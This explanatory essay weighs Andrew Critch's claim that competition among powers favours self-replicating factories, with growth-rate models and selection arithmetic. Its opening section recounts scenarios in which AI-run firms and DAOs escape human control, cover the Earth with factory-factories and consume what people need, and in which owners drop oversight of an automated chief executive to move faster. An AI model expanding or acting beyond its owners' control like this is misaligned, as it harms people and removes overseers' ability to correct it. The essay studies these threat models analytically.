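# Whether competition speeds the development of self-replicating production systems

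## The claim and the terms it uses

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines and factories that can make all or nearly all of what is needed to build more of itself, without human labour. Nobody has built one. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the mid-twentieth century, and NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, contains a design for a lunar factory that would mine its own ore and build copies of itself. Industry can already make nearly everything a factory needs except its workers, so progress in AI and robotics, which could replace them, has revived interest in the subject.

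One open question is whether self-replicating production systems are more likely to appear, or would appear sooner, among many competing powers than under a single one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in 2021 that competition favours them.

### Critch's stories and his conjecture

The suggestion comes from a blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which Critch describes ways AI could lead to human extinction with no single person, company or machine to blame. In the main story, the Production Web, competing software companies sell managers a tool that recommends business decisions, and it turns out the tool can do the managers' jobs. Firms that hold back from using it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start to trade among themselves,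 along with new "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything given the right materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. In time this network becomes self-sufficient, slips out of human control and uses up the farmland, water and air that people need to survive. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and governments reacting differently. Both versions end the same way. He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which works like a control loop that keeps eliminating slower methods of production, whoever uses them.

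A faster version replaces the companies with DAOs. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an organization in which software carries out the rules and transactions; in Critch's story AI systems do the work. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new currency, so it releases free bargaining software that looks for profitable deals, emails the parties and takes a cut. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, start AI research programmes, and by day 150 have arrangements with almost every major company. Within six months several of them have hired mining and construction companies to supply raw materials and build large, well-defended plants. They have also hired manufacturing and robotics companies so that the DAOs can build the machines that will run those plants. In the second year three DAOs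 begin to cover the surface of the Earth with factories that mine, manufacture and assemble more factories. Each of these "factory-factories", as Critch calls them, takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. The three DAOs agree to divide the planet, and each then expands and fortifies its own sector as quickly as it can.

The claim appears in the last paragraph before the post's conclusion. Critch says he is sure that a single agency could build the same Earth-covering cascade, but he argues that factory-factories "might be more likely to develop under multipolar conditions than under unipolar conditions" because competitive pressure selects for agents (companies or DAOs) that produce things more quickly for trading and competing with others.

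The claim consists of one hedged comparison and a proposed cause. Critch offers no model of the selection, no estimate of how much "more likely" the outcome is, and no historical case. The story doesn't provide this support either, because each DAO starts with an objective that Critch loosely describes as "maximizing production and exchange". A lone DAO with that objective would have much the same reason to cover the Earth with factories, so most of the plot could happen without competition. Competition is needed to explain why agents with such objectives would arise and win out over agents with more modest ones.

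Critch's later papers develop the story of competing companies more than they compare it with development under a single power. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the self-sufficient network to two competitive pressures. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. This account is sharper than the 2021 one, but it explains how many firms could come to form a closed loop and leaves open whether a single power would have taken longer to do so. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman 2025) describes a scenario in which rival robotics companies have machines that, by 2029, mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. During a standoff with governments, the companies then expand their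 fleets beyond what their customers want. This scenario also assumes rivalry, and the paper doesn't include a single-power version for comparison.

Other people have mostly argued about related questions. In a long objection to the 2021 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether automated firms would stop serving their owners. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, compares how likely and how safe it would be to have one powerful AI system or several. The closest formal work is *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in demand, because most of the lost sales fall on rivals. Competing firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. A single owner of all the firms would bear the whole loss and, by the same reasoning,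 automate less, which lends some support to Critch's claim. But the effect depends on sales to the laid-off workers, who matter much less to factories that sell mainly to other factories, as those in the Production Web come to do.

### Replication and closure

Von Neumann's best-known design was a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It reads a tape of instructions, picks out the parts listed, assembles them into a duplicate, copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. NASA's study team pointed out that this machine is supplied with rather advanced parts, which a factory on the Moon would have to make. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" that would grow, using only local materials, into a plant able to replicate.

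A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it makes for itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) test for closure by asking whether what the system can make equals or exceeds what it consists of. They apply this test to matter, energy and information, meaning the control of the whole process. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that full closure requires the factory to make every component and every tool that makes the components. A factory that can make all its parts, but makes some of them slowly, will replicate only as fast as it can make those parts.

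Partial closure can greatly reduce what a plant must import. Freitas and Merkle report studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent for particular uses. Engineers call the parts that must still be imported "vitamin parts". At 96 percent closure, a plant imports 4 tonnes of every 100 it builds, which is 25 times less than it would import with no closure. The plant still cannot keep growing faster than its supply of vitamin parts. Microchips head most lists of these parts because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment.

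A producer that lacks chips can buy them, as the companies in the Production Web do. No single company is closed, but their trading network is. Any statement about closure therefore has to specify a boundary, which may be drawn around a plant, a firm, a country or a whole market. It also has to specify what is being produced. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Freitas and Merkle cite as an early case of nearly complete closure, made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines on one site. It used them to build cars, not more River Rouges, so it was very self-sufficient but was not a factory-factory.

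Self-replicating production systems already exist if the system's boundary is drawn widely enough. All the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, and Freitas and Merkle treat this as proof that full closure in materials and energy is possible. They call a system self-replicating even if humans operate it. Critch's factory-factories are a narrower class that needs no human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe AI-directed robots that would replace this labour and could do every physical task in the economy, including making more robots. They expect early robots to specialise in making more robots because that work will be so valuable. They add that people could choose not to automate so far, but that economic incentives favour doing so.

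### One power or many

A condition is multipolar when several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest, and unipolar when one agent can overrule all the others. Critch uses the words slightly differently: "multipolar" for worlds with several AI-enabled superpowers and "unipolar" for worlds with just one. In the paragraph that contains his claim, he also uses "singleton" and "unipolar conditions" as though they meant the same thing.

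The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing could thwart, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone has adopted would qualify. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

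According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space, in which rivals spend more than they would if they decided together. But a singleton may also have extra layers of bureaucracy, and if it stagnates, there is no healthier society to overtake it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

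Monopolies and dominant states face outside pressures that a singleton would escape. A monopolist is the only seller in a market, but a state can tax it, regulate it or break it up, and its investors can put their money elsewhere. A dominant state has no such authority over it, but rivals outside its borders can arm, form alliances and copy its machines. The past behavior of monopolies and dominant states is evidence about concentrated power, but it applies to a singleton only after allowing for these pressures.

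A singleton may also contain a lot of competition. Bostrom stresses that it need not be monolithic and could include many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. This complicates Critch's contrast, because his stories have competition at several levels at once. Firms compete for customers in the original Production Web. In the version where the banks adapt, states compete too. Some loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter states must follow or lose importance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with other nations offering tax incentives to those companies, while a country that tries to regulate them faces economic collapse. In the DAO version, the competitors are AI systems.

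A world government could end rivalry among states while firms still competed fiercely. If competition among firms is what produces factory-factories, that world would get them about as readily as a divided one, and Critch's comparison would be much weaker than if the pressure came from states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the usual reasoning about states: with no authority above them, they put their own strength first for the sake of security, and the ability to automate labour could become a source of that strength. Military rivals also have a motive for closure that trading firms lack. In one scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, countries use robots to do without foreign suppliers, even where trade would be more efficient, because they don't want to depend on anyone.

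### What competition might change

Let $T$ be the date on which the first self-replicating production system starts work, with $T = \infty$ if none ever does. "More likely to develop" can refer to the probability that $T$ is finite or to how early $T$ falls. How fast the system grows afterwards and how far it spreads before something stops it are separate quantities. Read literally, Critch's sentence is about the probability that $T$ is finite. But if both kinds of world would build such a system given enough time, they can differ only in how early they do so. His stated cause, selection for agents that produce more quickly, bears most directly on how fast the system grows.

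Competition can speed development by one measure and slow it by another. Suppose rival powers build their first self-replicating factory in year 10, and their combined total doubles every four years because they duplicate one another's work. In a second scenario, a single power builds its first factory in year 15 but pools its resources and doubles its total every year. Its total passes the rivals' before the end of year 17, and by year 20 it has 32 factories to their five or six. The single power chooses to stop when it reaches 1,024 in year 25. The rivals reach that number in year 50 and continue until they run out of ore. In this example, competition makes the system arrive earlier and spread further, but grow more slowly.

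The numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in a model of AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares scenarios that include rival blocs and an open research ecosystem. The rival blocs reach AI of human-level generality first, after about 9.0 years. They then need about 4.4 more years to reach superintelligence, which is longer than the open ecosystem needs, despite their greater research effort. The modellers assumed both the extra effort and a longer delay in passing advances between competitors, so the result shows only that reaching the first milestone sooner can be followed by slower progress. It is not evidence of how competition would affect the timing or speed of factory development.

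Competition could affect these outcomes in three ways. One, identified by Critch, is selection among producers. Those that grow faster come to make up more of the total, so average behaviour shifts even if no individual producer changes. Selection requires differences between producers and enough time for those differences to have an effect.

Even before any power has outgrown another, fear of being overtaken can lead one that would rather wait to build now, because a rival may build first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial form of this motive, in which rapid growth opens up newly valuable resources and rewards whoever is most willing to grab them before others do. Critch's claim does not include this motive, but his story does, since the three DAOs expand and fortify with a future war in mind.

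The number of independent decision-makers matters even if they don't compete or know of one another. If a hundred governments or companies can each start a self-replicating system, it is prevented only if all hundred refuse, whereas under a singleton one refusal is enough.

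## How fast such a system could grow

A self-replicating production system can grow only so fast, even if its owners put everything it makes into expansion. Machines take time to build, they need materials that other machines have to produce, and some new ones only replace those that have worn out. The fastest steady rate within these limits is the maximum growth rate, which economists also call the von Neumann growth rate because von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. Critch's claim relies on competition favouring faster producers, so it matters how high this rate is and whether competition can raise it or only push producers closer to it.

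### The fastest steady rate

A hypothetical economy has two industries, steel smelting and machine building. Robots do all the work, and both industries use the same general-purpose machine. In a smelter, a machine produces 40 tonnes of steel a year. In a workshop, a machine takes two years and 20 tonnes of steel to build another. One machine in ten wears out each year.

If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 20 in the smelters and 80 in the workshops. The smelters make 800 tonnes of steel a year, and the workshops turn all of it into 40 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, so the economy gains 30. With 50 machines in each industry, the workshops build only 25 a year, and 1,500 tonnes of steel go unused. With 10 in the smelters and 90 in the workshops, the smelters make enough steel for only 20 new machines a year, and more than half of the workshop machines sit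 idle.

Adding up machine time gives the same answer. A new machine takes two machine-years in the workshop and half a machine-year of smelting, so each existing machine can produce 1/2.5 = 0.4 of a new one per year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear leaves a maximum growth rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, if new machines go to work at once, their number doubles every ln 2/0.3 ≈ 2.3 years. Cutting workshop time to 1.5 machine-years would raise the maximum rate to 0.4 a year.

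Real economies have hundreds of industries that depend on each other in circles: steelmaking uses electricity, and power stations contain steel. Let $x$ list the annual output of every industry. For each unit of output, the table $A$ records the materials and energy that an industry uses up, $K$ records the buildings and equipment it ties up, and $D$ records how much of them it must replace each year. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate $g$, then

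$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx.$$

The left side is everything the economy produces, and the right side is the output used for inputs, replacements and new capital. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, implies that only one mix of industries can keep growing in this way when all the industries depend on one another. The $g$ for that mix is the maximum growth rate. An economy with a different mix has to build up the industries it is short of before it can grow that fast.

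### Binder's estimate from US industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who trained as a physicist, filled in these tables for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started with government figures on what 398 industries bought from each other in 2017. He added estimates of each industry's buildings and equipment, how quickly they wear out, and the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work, every industry keeps its 2017 methods, and the country reinvests everything it makes.

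If robots and AI cost nothing, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year at plants' current operating hours, which means doubling in 1.1 years. The rate rises to 0.85 if plants stop only for things like maintenance and cooling, and to 1.38 if they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two figures.

He then adds the costs a real system would have. A $30,000 robot body working almost nonstop replaces about four full-time workers, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment replaces about 130. The table shows his annual growth rates as he adds each cost to the ones above it.

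| Cost added | Today's hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If nothing were consumed, a US-style economy running around the clock would double about every 1.2 years. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, the growth rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54.

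Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because equipment waiting to start work could otherwise have been producing more equipment. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate $a$, but each addition takes $\tau$ years to start work. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies $g = ae^{-g\tau}$. If $a$ is 1, a six-month delay cuts growth from 1 to about 0.70, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.43. With the two-year delay, doubling $a$ raises growth only to 0.60. Binder's 0.59 assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

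Two of Binder's results are more sensitive to costs than he suggests in his summaries. In an essay for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that growth would not slow significantly if robots and chips cost ten times as much. But in his own calculation, this increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing, because he relies on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

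The other result concerns energy. Poorer ores slow growth only slightly, but oil would run short before the economy had five times its present stock of buildings and equipment, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder allows for this in the table by doubling the equipment needed for mining and for oil and gas. When he models an all-electric economy directly, growth falls much further, to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Both figures use projected 2030 costs and exclude any delays. He accepts that four hours of storage is too little. The 0.59 therefore looks optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, at least with today's methods.

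### Slower at first, then perhaps much faster

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth at these rates. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of US output but would make up 17 percent of the fastest-growing mix. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. During this period, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output would hardly speed growth, even for a power determined to outgrow its rivals, because the industries that make machinery and metals can't expand any faster.

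Better methods could raise the maximum growth rate once the economy has adjusted. Binder's central estimate is a rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, if producers redesign their plants for robots using only technology that already exists or once did. They could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers would be a bad investment at today's wages, but it uses less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern mill with five, so it suits an economy in which labour is nearly free. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as industry replaced workers with machines. How far producers could reverse this decline is uncertain, because many goods have changed too much to compare across seventy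 years.

Energy is the tightest limit on growth. Solar panels can't multiply faster than they produce the energy needed to make more panels. More generally, if an industry takes $P$ years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, the whole economy's growth rate can't exceed $1/P$. With today's solar technology, Binder puts $P$ at about 1.6 years for electricity generation, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. He estimates that a future system of very thin panels, designed to last one year, could double in roughly ten days to a month, even counting the factories that make the panels. That system would need solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and the estimate doesn't settle whether more complicated products, such as robots and chips, could multiply as quickly.

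*The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that Davidson and Hadshar call rough, describes a similar acceleration in three stages. First, AI watches human workers through phone cameras and tells them what to do, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work, doubling in number about once a year at first. Finally, machines that build on the scale of atoms might double in days or weeks.

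Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing in 2022, when manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth, which suggests a doubling every two years. They expect that skilful AI management would cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate to between one and two years because building new factories that fast would be very expensive, then shorten it again because AI would replace the human planning and engineering included in the robot's price. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so the match with Binder's result is not independent confirmation.

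Davidson and Hadshar base their case for acceleration on experience in other industries, where costs tend to fall as total production rises. If robots become half as expensive to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think this would take between one and five doublings of the number of robots. They use animals as a guide to the eventual speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that things with brains can replicate quickly, but making robots also requires producing materials such as steel, which fruit flies don't need.

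The factory-factories in Critch's 2021 post grow faster than any of these estimates. If each one produces five more a day and all of them survive, their number grows sixfold daily, doubling about every nine hours. Starting from a single one-hectare factory, they would cover all the land on Earth in 13 days. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, the same expansion would take about 40 years, if the materials lasted. Critch took no position on how fast this could really happen, and his claim about competition doesn't require this speed. An expansion that took 40 years might, however, give governments time to react.

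### Unautomated work, chips and the present state of robots

Some jobs may remain hard to automate long after the rest have been automated. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of people. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years, by which time he expects robots to have taken over the last tasks. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining work and are willing to do it. If robots remain unable to do the last tasks, a shortage of people would limit growth just as a shortage of vitamin parts (those the system cannot make itself) would.

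Chip production could slow growth because it depends on extremely specialised equipment that takes a long time to build, and spending more may not shorten the wait by much. Even expensive chips would take up a small share of resources in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output and all electronics about 6 percent, but the chip industry might still be unable to double every year. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, but he hasn't studied them in detail, and averages across a broad industry could hide a bottleneck of this kind.

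Natural resources may limit how long rapid growth lasts more than how fast it begins. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* includes the objection that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Thirtyfold growth is about five doublings, which would take about six years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Binder agrees that oil would run out before output grew that much, but he expects producers to find substitutes. His figures also measure physical output, which could rise much more than GDP because goods that machines make in huge quantities become very cheap.

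The biggest assumption is full automation, which economists broadly accept would matter a great deal if it happened. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that if machines could also do research, growth could keep accelerating, because new ideas would multiply along with labour and capital. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a longer review of the same arguments, warns against high confidence because such predictions apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because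 Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and his tables contain no evidence about whether or when it will come.

Robots are still a long way from replicating themselves. According to Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, and the world's stock of all robots had taken six years to double. Prices have become less of an obstacle. In August 2026 Binder reported that Unitree, a Chinese company, was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder says that current AI is not close to doing all human work, and that the economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build more. Cheap humanoids could become part of a self-replicating system, but the system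 would also need robots able to run the mines, steel mills and chip plants that supply the robot factory.

### How much of the output goes back in

A system grows at its maximum rate only if its owners reinvest everything. In the steel-and-machines economy, owners who sell 15 of the 30 extra machines they make each year halve their growth rate. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. They don't build more factories partly because there would be nobody to staff them. Robots would solve the staffing problem, but people would still want to consume some of what is produced.

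Economists often ask what a planner would do if they controlled a whole economy and wanted its people to live well over time. Let $\lambda$ be the maximum growth rate. The discount rate $\rho$ is how much less the planner values well-being for each year it is delayed. The elasticity of marginal utility $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of giving them one more unit.

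By putting off some consumption and reinvesting it, the planner makes it grow at rate $\lambda$. Meanwhile its value per unit falls at rate $\rho$ because of the delay and at rate $\eta g$ because people are getting richer. The planner has no reason to shift consumption either way when these effects balance, so that $\lambda = \rho + \eta g$. Growth is then

$$g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\eta}.$$

With a maximum rate of 0.80 and a discount rate of 0.02, a planner with an elasticity of 1 reinvests nearly all net output, and the economy grows at 0.78 a year and doubles in about 0.9 years. With an elasticity of 1.35, the planner reinvests 72 percent, growth falls to 0.58 and doubling takes 1.2 years. With an elasticity of 2, the planner reinvests about half, growth falls to 0.39 and doubling takes 1.8 years. In a survey of more than 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common answer was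 1 and the average was 1.35. He also reports other estimates of up to about 2.

The discount rate can also matter. A discount rate of about 0.10 and an elasticity of about 1.5 reproduce the last row of Binder's table. He points out that the risk of political upheaval or catastrophe could justify a high rate, since the returns on investment may never arrive. By this logic, a single power that felt secure might reinvest more than one that expected to be overthrown.

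The formula describes a single planner, so comparing its growth rate with that of rivals who reinvest everything gives a rough idea of how much competition could add. Such rivals would grow at 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the planner with an elasticity of 1.35. When the discount rate is low, the rivals grow about $\eta$ times as fast as the planner, so for elasticities between 1 and 2, competition could at most roughly double the growth rate. That is a modest gain over a planner who wants people to prosper. Competition could matter far more if the single power cared little for growth and chose to stop at 1,024 factories or never to build one. Binder expects rivals to reinvest heavily, since countries that save less would soon fall behind those that save more.

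The number of competitors doesn't change the maximum growth rate as long as techniques and closure stay the same and small producers are as efficient as large ones. Five firms that each use four machines to smelt steel and 16 to build machines grow at the same 0.3 a year as one owner with all 100 machines. One smelting company and four workshops that trade with each other also grow at that rate. Rivals that refused to trade might each have to build a chip plant and run it at half capacity, which would lower the maximum for all of them.

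Competition could also change the techniques producers use. A country worried about its rivals might burn coal when a secure one would accept the slower growth of an all-electric economy. Competition could also affect when growth starts. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

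## Selection among competing producers

The cause that Critch's 2021 post proposes is selection: faster producers come to own more of the factories, so the average growth rate rises.

The argument requires that producers grow at different rates, that the differences last, and that fast producers turn their gains into further growth. If all three are true, the average growth rate must rise, but each can fail. Rivals that use the same machines and reinvest everything all grow at the same rate. A producer with a better method loses its lead once others copy the method. And a very productive company won't grow if its owners spend the profits or a government taxes them away.

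### The variance rule

Let $s_i$ be producer $i$'s share of all productive capacity and $g_i$ its growth rate. The average growth rate, weighted by size, is $\bar g = \sum_i s_i g_i$. A producer that grows faster than average gains share in proportion to the difference:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i(g_i - \bar g).$$

If each producer's own growth rate stays the same, the average changes only because the shares do:

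$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \sum_i g_i\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \sum_i s_i g_i(g_i-\bar g) = \sum_i s_i(g_i-\bar g)^2.$$

The last step works because the deviations from the average, weighted by share, add up to zero. The result is the variance of the growth rates, so the average rises quickly when those rates differ widely, slowly when they are similar, and not at all once they are equal.

The rule is called Fisher's principle, after Ronald Fisher, who derived a version of it for natural selection in 1930. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applied it to competing firms. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) argues that economies seldom meet the principle's conditions, because it assumes a constant environment, while real markets keep changing which firms they favour. Firms compete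 for workers and capital as well as customers, and something that helps a firm in one of these markets can hurt it in another.

A more general rule, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, allows producers to change as well. In this setting it adds a second term:

$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt} = \operatorname{Var}(g) + \sum_i s_i\frac{dg_i}{dt}.$$

The first term in Price's equation is selection, and the second is the average change within producers, such as when they copy a rival's robots. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, counts the equation among three lasting contributions by Price. The equation also applies to characteristics other than growth. For instance, selection raises the average level of automation at a rate equal to the covariance between automation and growth. If highly automated firms don't grow faster than the rest, selection won't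 make an industry more automated.

### Two rival countries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

The table extends this example to ten years and compares the two countries with a single power that starts with all their factories. In one version the single power grows at 0.60 a year, the countries' initial average, and in the other it reinvests everything. Output is in multiples of the starting level.

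| Years | Rivals' combined output | Rivals' average growth rate | Single power growing at 0.60 | Single power growing at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.68 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.75 | 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 1,518 | 0.79 | 403 | 2,981 |

The variance is 0.04 at the start, so the rivals' average growth rate begins to rise by 0.04 a year. The rise slows as the faster country comes to hold most of the factories, and the average approaches 0.80. The rivals end up permanently about ten months behind a single power that reinvests everything, because half their factories began in the slower country.

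Selection therefore gives the rivals an advantage only over a single power that chooses moderate growth. Such a choice is plausible, because the planner in the previous section with an elasticity of 1.35 would choose growth of 0.58 a year. A single power that wanted as many factories as possible would not need selection, since it could adopt the fastest method everywhere.

With more rivals, at least one is more likely to grow quickly. Suppose each power's growth rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.80. On average, a lone power would grow at 0.40 and the fastest of nine rivals at 0.72. Selection would then move the rivals' average growth rate towards that of the fastest. This comparison assumes that ruling alone doesn't change how much a power wants to grow.

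The differences in growth rates also have to last. If the two countries swapped rates every year, each would be 403 times its original size after ten years. Their combined output would equal that of the slower single power, and selection would provide no benefit.

Even a lasting difference in growth rates takes time to shift production toward the faster-growing country. If that country started with only 1 percent of the factories, it would take about 11 years to reach half, and total output would by then have grown almost 200-fold. At growth rates more like today's, 3 percent a year in one country and 1 percent in the other, the same shift would take 230 years. Selection among firms can be quicker because firms can differ by much more than countries do. But if growth speeds up only after full automation, selection among whole economies could do little to bring forward the first self-replicating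 factory.

Selection can't favour a self-replicating factory until somebody has invented and built one. It can reward steps towards one, such as robots that work around the clock or software that completes deals faster, but each step has to pay for itself. Closure, where a system makes all its own parts, often won't. A robot maker that buys its chips from a specialist will probably outgrow one that spends its money on building a chip plant. In a market with reliable trade, selection would therefore tend to favour networks like the Production Web over self-sufficient firms.

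### The cost of other aims

Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about several things in the discussion under the 2021 post, and one of the main ones was how strong selection would be. Critch argued that agents whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to win out over agents that also care about things like people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that they would win, but thought it would happen very slowly. He wrote that if the average saver reinvests 99 percent and you reinvest 95 percent, your share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

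A simple continuous model gives a smaller loss. Suppose growth is proportional to the fraction of income that each person reinvests. While the whole economy grows by a factor $F$, someone who reinvests 95 percent grows by $F^{0.95/0.99}$. Their share of the total is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{F^{0.95/0.99}}{F} = F^{-0.04/0.99}.$$

For $F = 10{,}000$ this is 0.69, a loss of 31 percent.

Christiano's figure depends on how growth is divided into rounds. If everyone consumes part of their wealth, rather than part of their income, at the start of each round, and the rest then multiplies, each round reduces the 95-percent saver's share by a factor of 0.95/0.99. If the economy grows 10,000-fold in four rounds, the loss is 15 percent. If that growth takes 13 rounds, each roughly a doubling, the loss is about 42 percent, and it takes 17 rounds to reach half. Christiano didn't say how many rounds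 he had in mind, but his point holds in all of these cases, because a small difference in reinvestment matters only after an enormous amount of growth.

Someone who reinvested 72 percent of net output, like the planner with an elasticity of 1.35, would keep only about a thirteenth of their original share by the time rivals that reinvested everything had grown 10,000-fold. At a growth rate of 0.80 a year, that would take less than 12 years. Selection would have little effect on people who spent a few percent of their output on things other than reinvestment, but it would quickly reduce the influence of those who consumed as much as a prosperous society might like.

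Critch agreed that supporting humans is a very small burden in the long run. He thought that ignoring human values would give a much larger advantage early on, while several powers were still racing ahead with AI. In his example, a company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

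Oversight of this kind takes time, and the delay can reduce a producer's share much more than giving up the few percent of income in Christiano's example. In the previous section's model of construction delays, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 a year grows at 0.70 if new capital takes six months to start work. If human approval adds a month to every expansion, growth falls to about 0.67, and a producer loses roughly 31 percent of its share while its rivals grow 10,000-fold, the same loss as in the continuous version of Christiano's example. If approval adds a year, growth falls to 0.48, and the producer keeps only about one-eighteenth of its share over the same period. Critch's reply is therefore plausible if oversight is slow, but weak if an owner can review a month's decisions in an afternoon while construction continues.

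Christiano also objected that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than selection would take back, and that war can redistribute wealth even faster. He asked why people who care about human flourishing couldn't invest just as heavily as those who want only power. Critch answered that they could, but that the easiest way would often be to copy or buy into the most ruthless companies. The disagreement matters a great deal for what happens to people, but less for the growth of factories, because production expands quickly whether the ruthless companies win or everyone else copies them. Christiano accepted that competition leads firms to produce and save a lot.

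When returns are uncertain, a producer that invests heavily can still lose. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled which investors end up with a market's wealth. Among investors who save at the same rate, the wealth tends to go to those with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is different from the highest expected profit. For example, a project that is equally likely to triple an investor's money in a year or lose 90 percent of it has an expected gain of 55 percent. But an investor who puts everything into it each year has only 30 percent of the original sum after one good year and one bad one. An investor who starts each year with half in cash has 110 percent after the same two years. Over many years, the more cautious investor almost always ends up richer.

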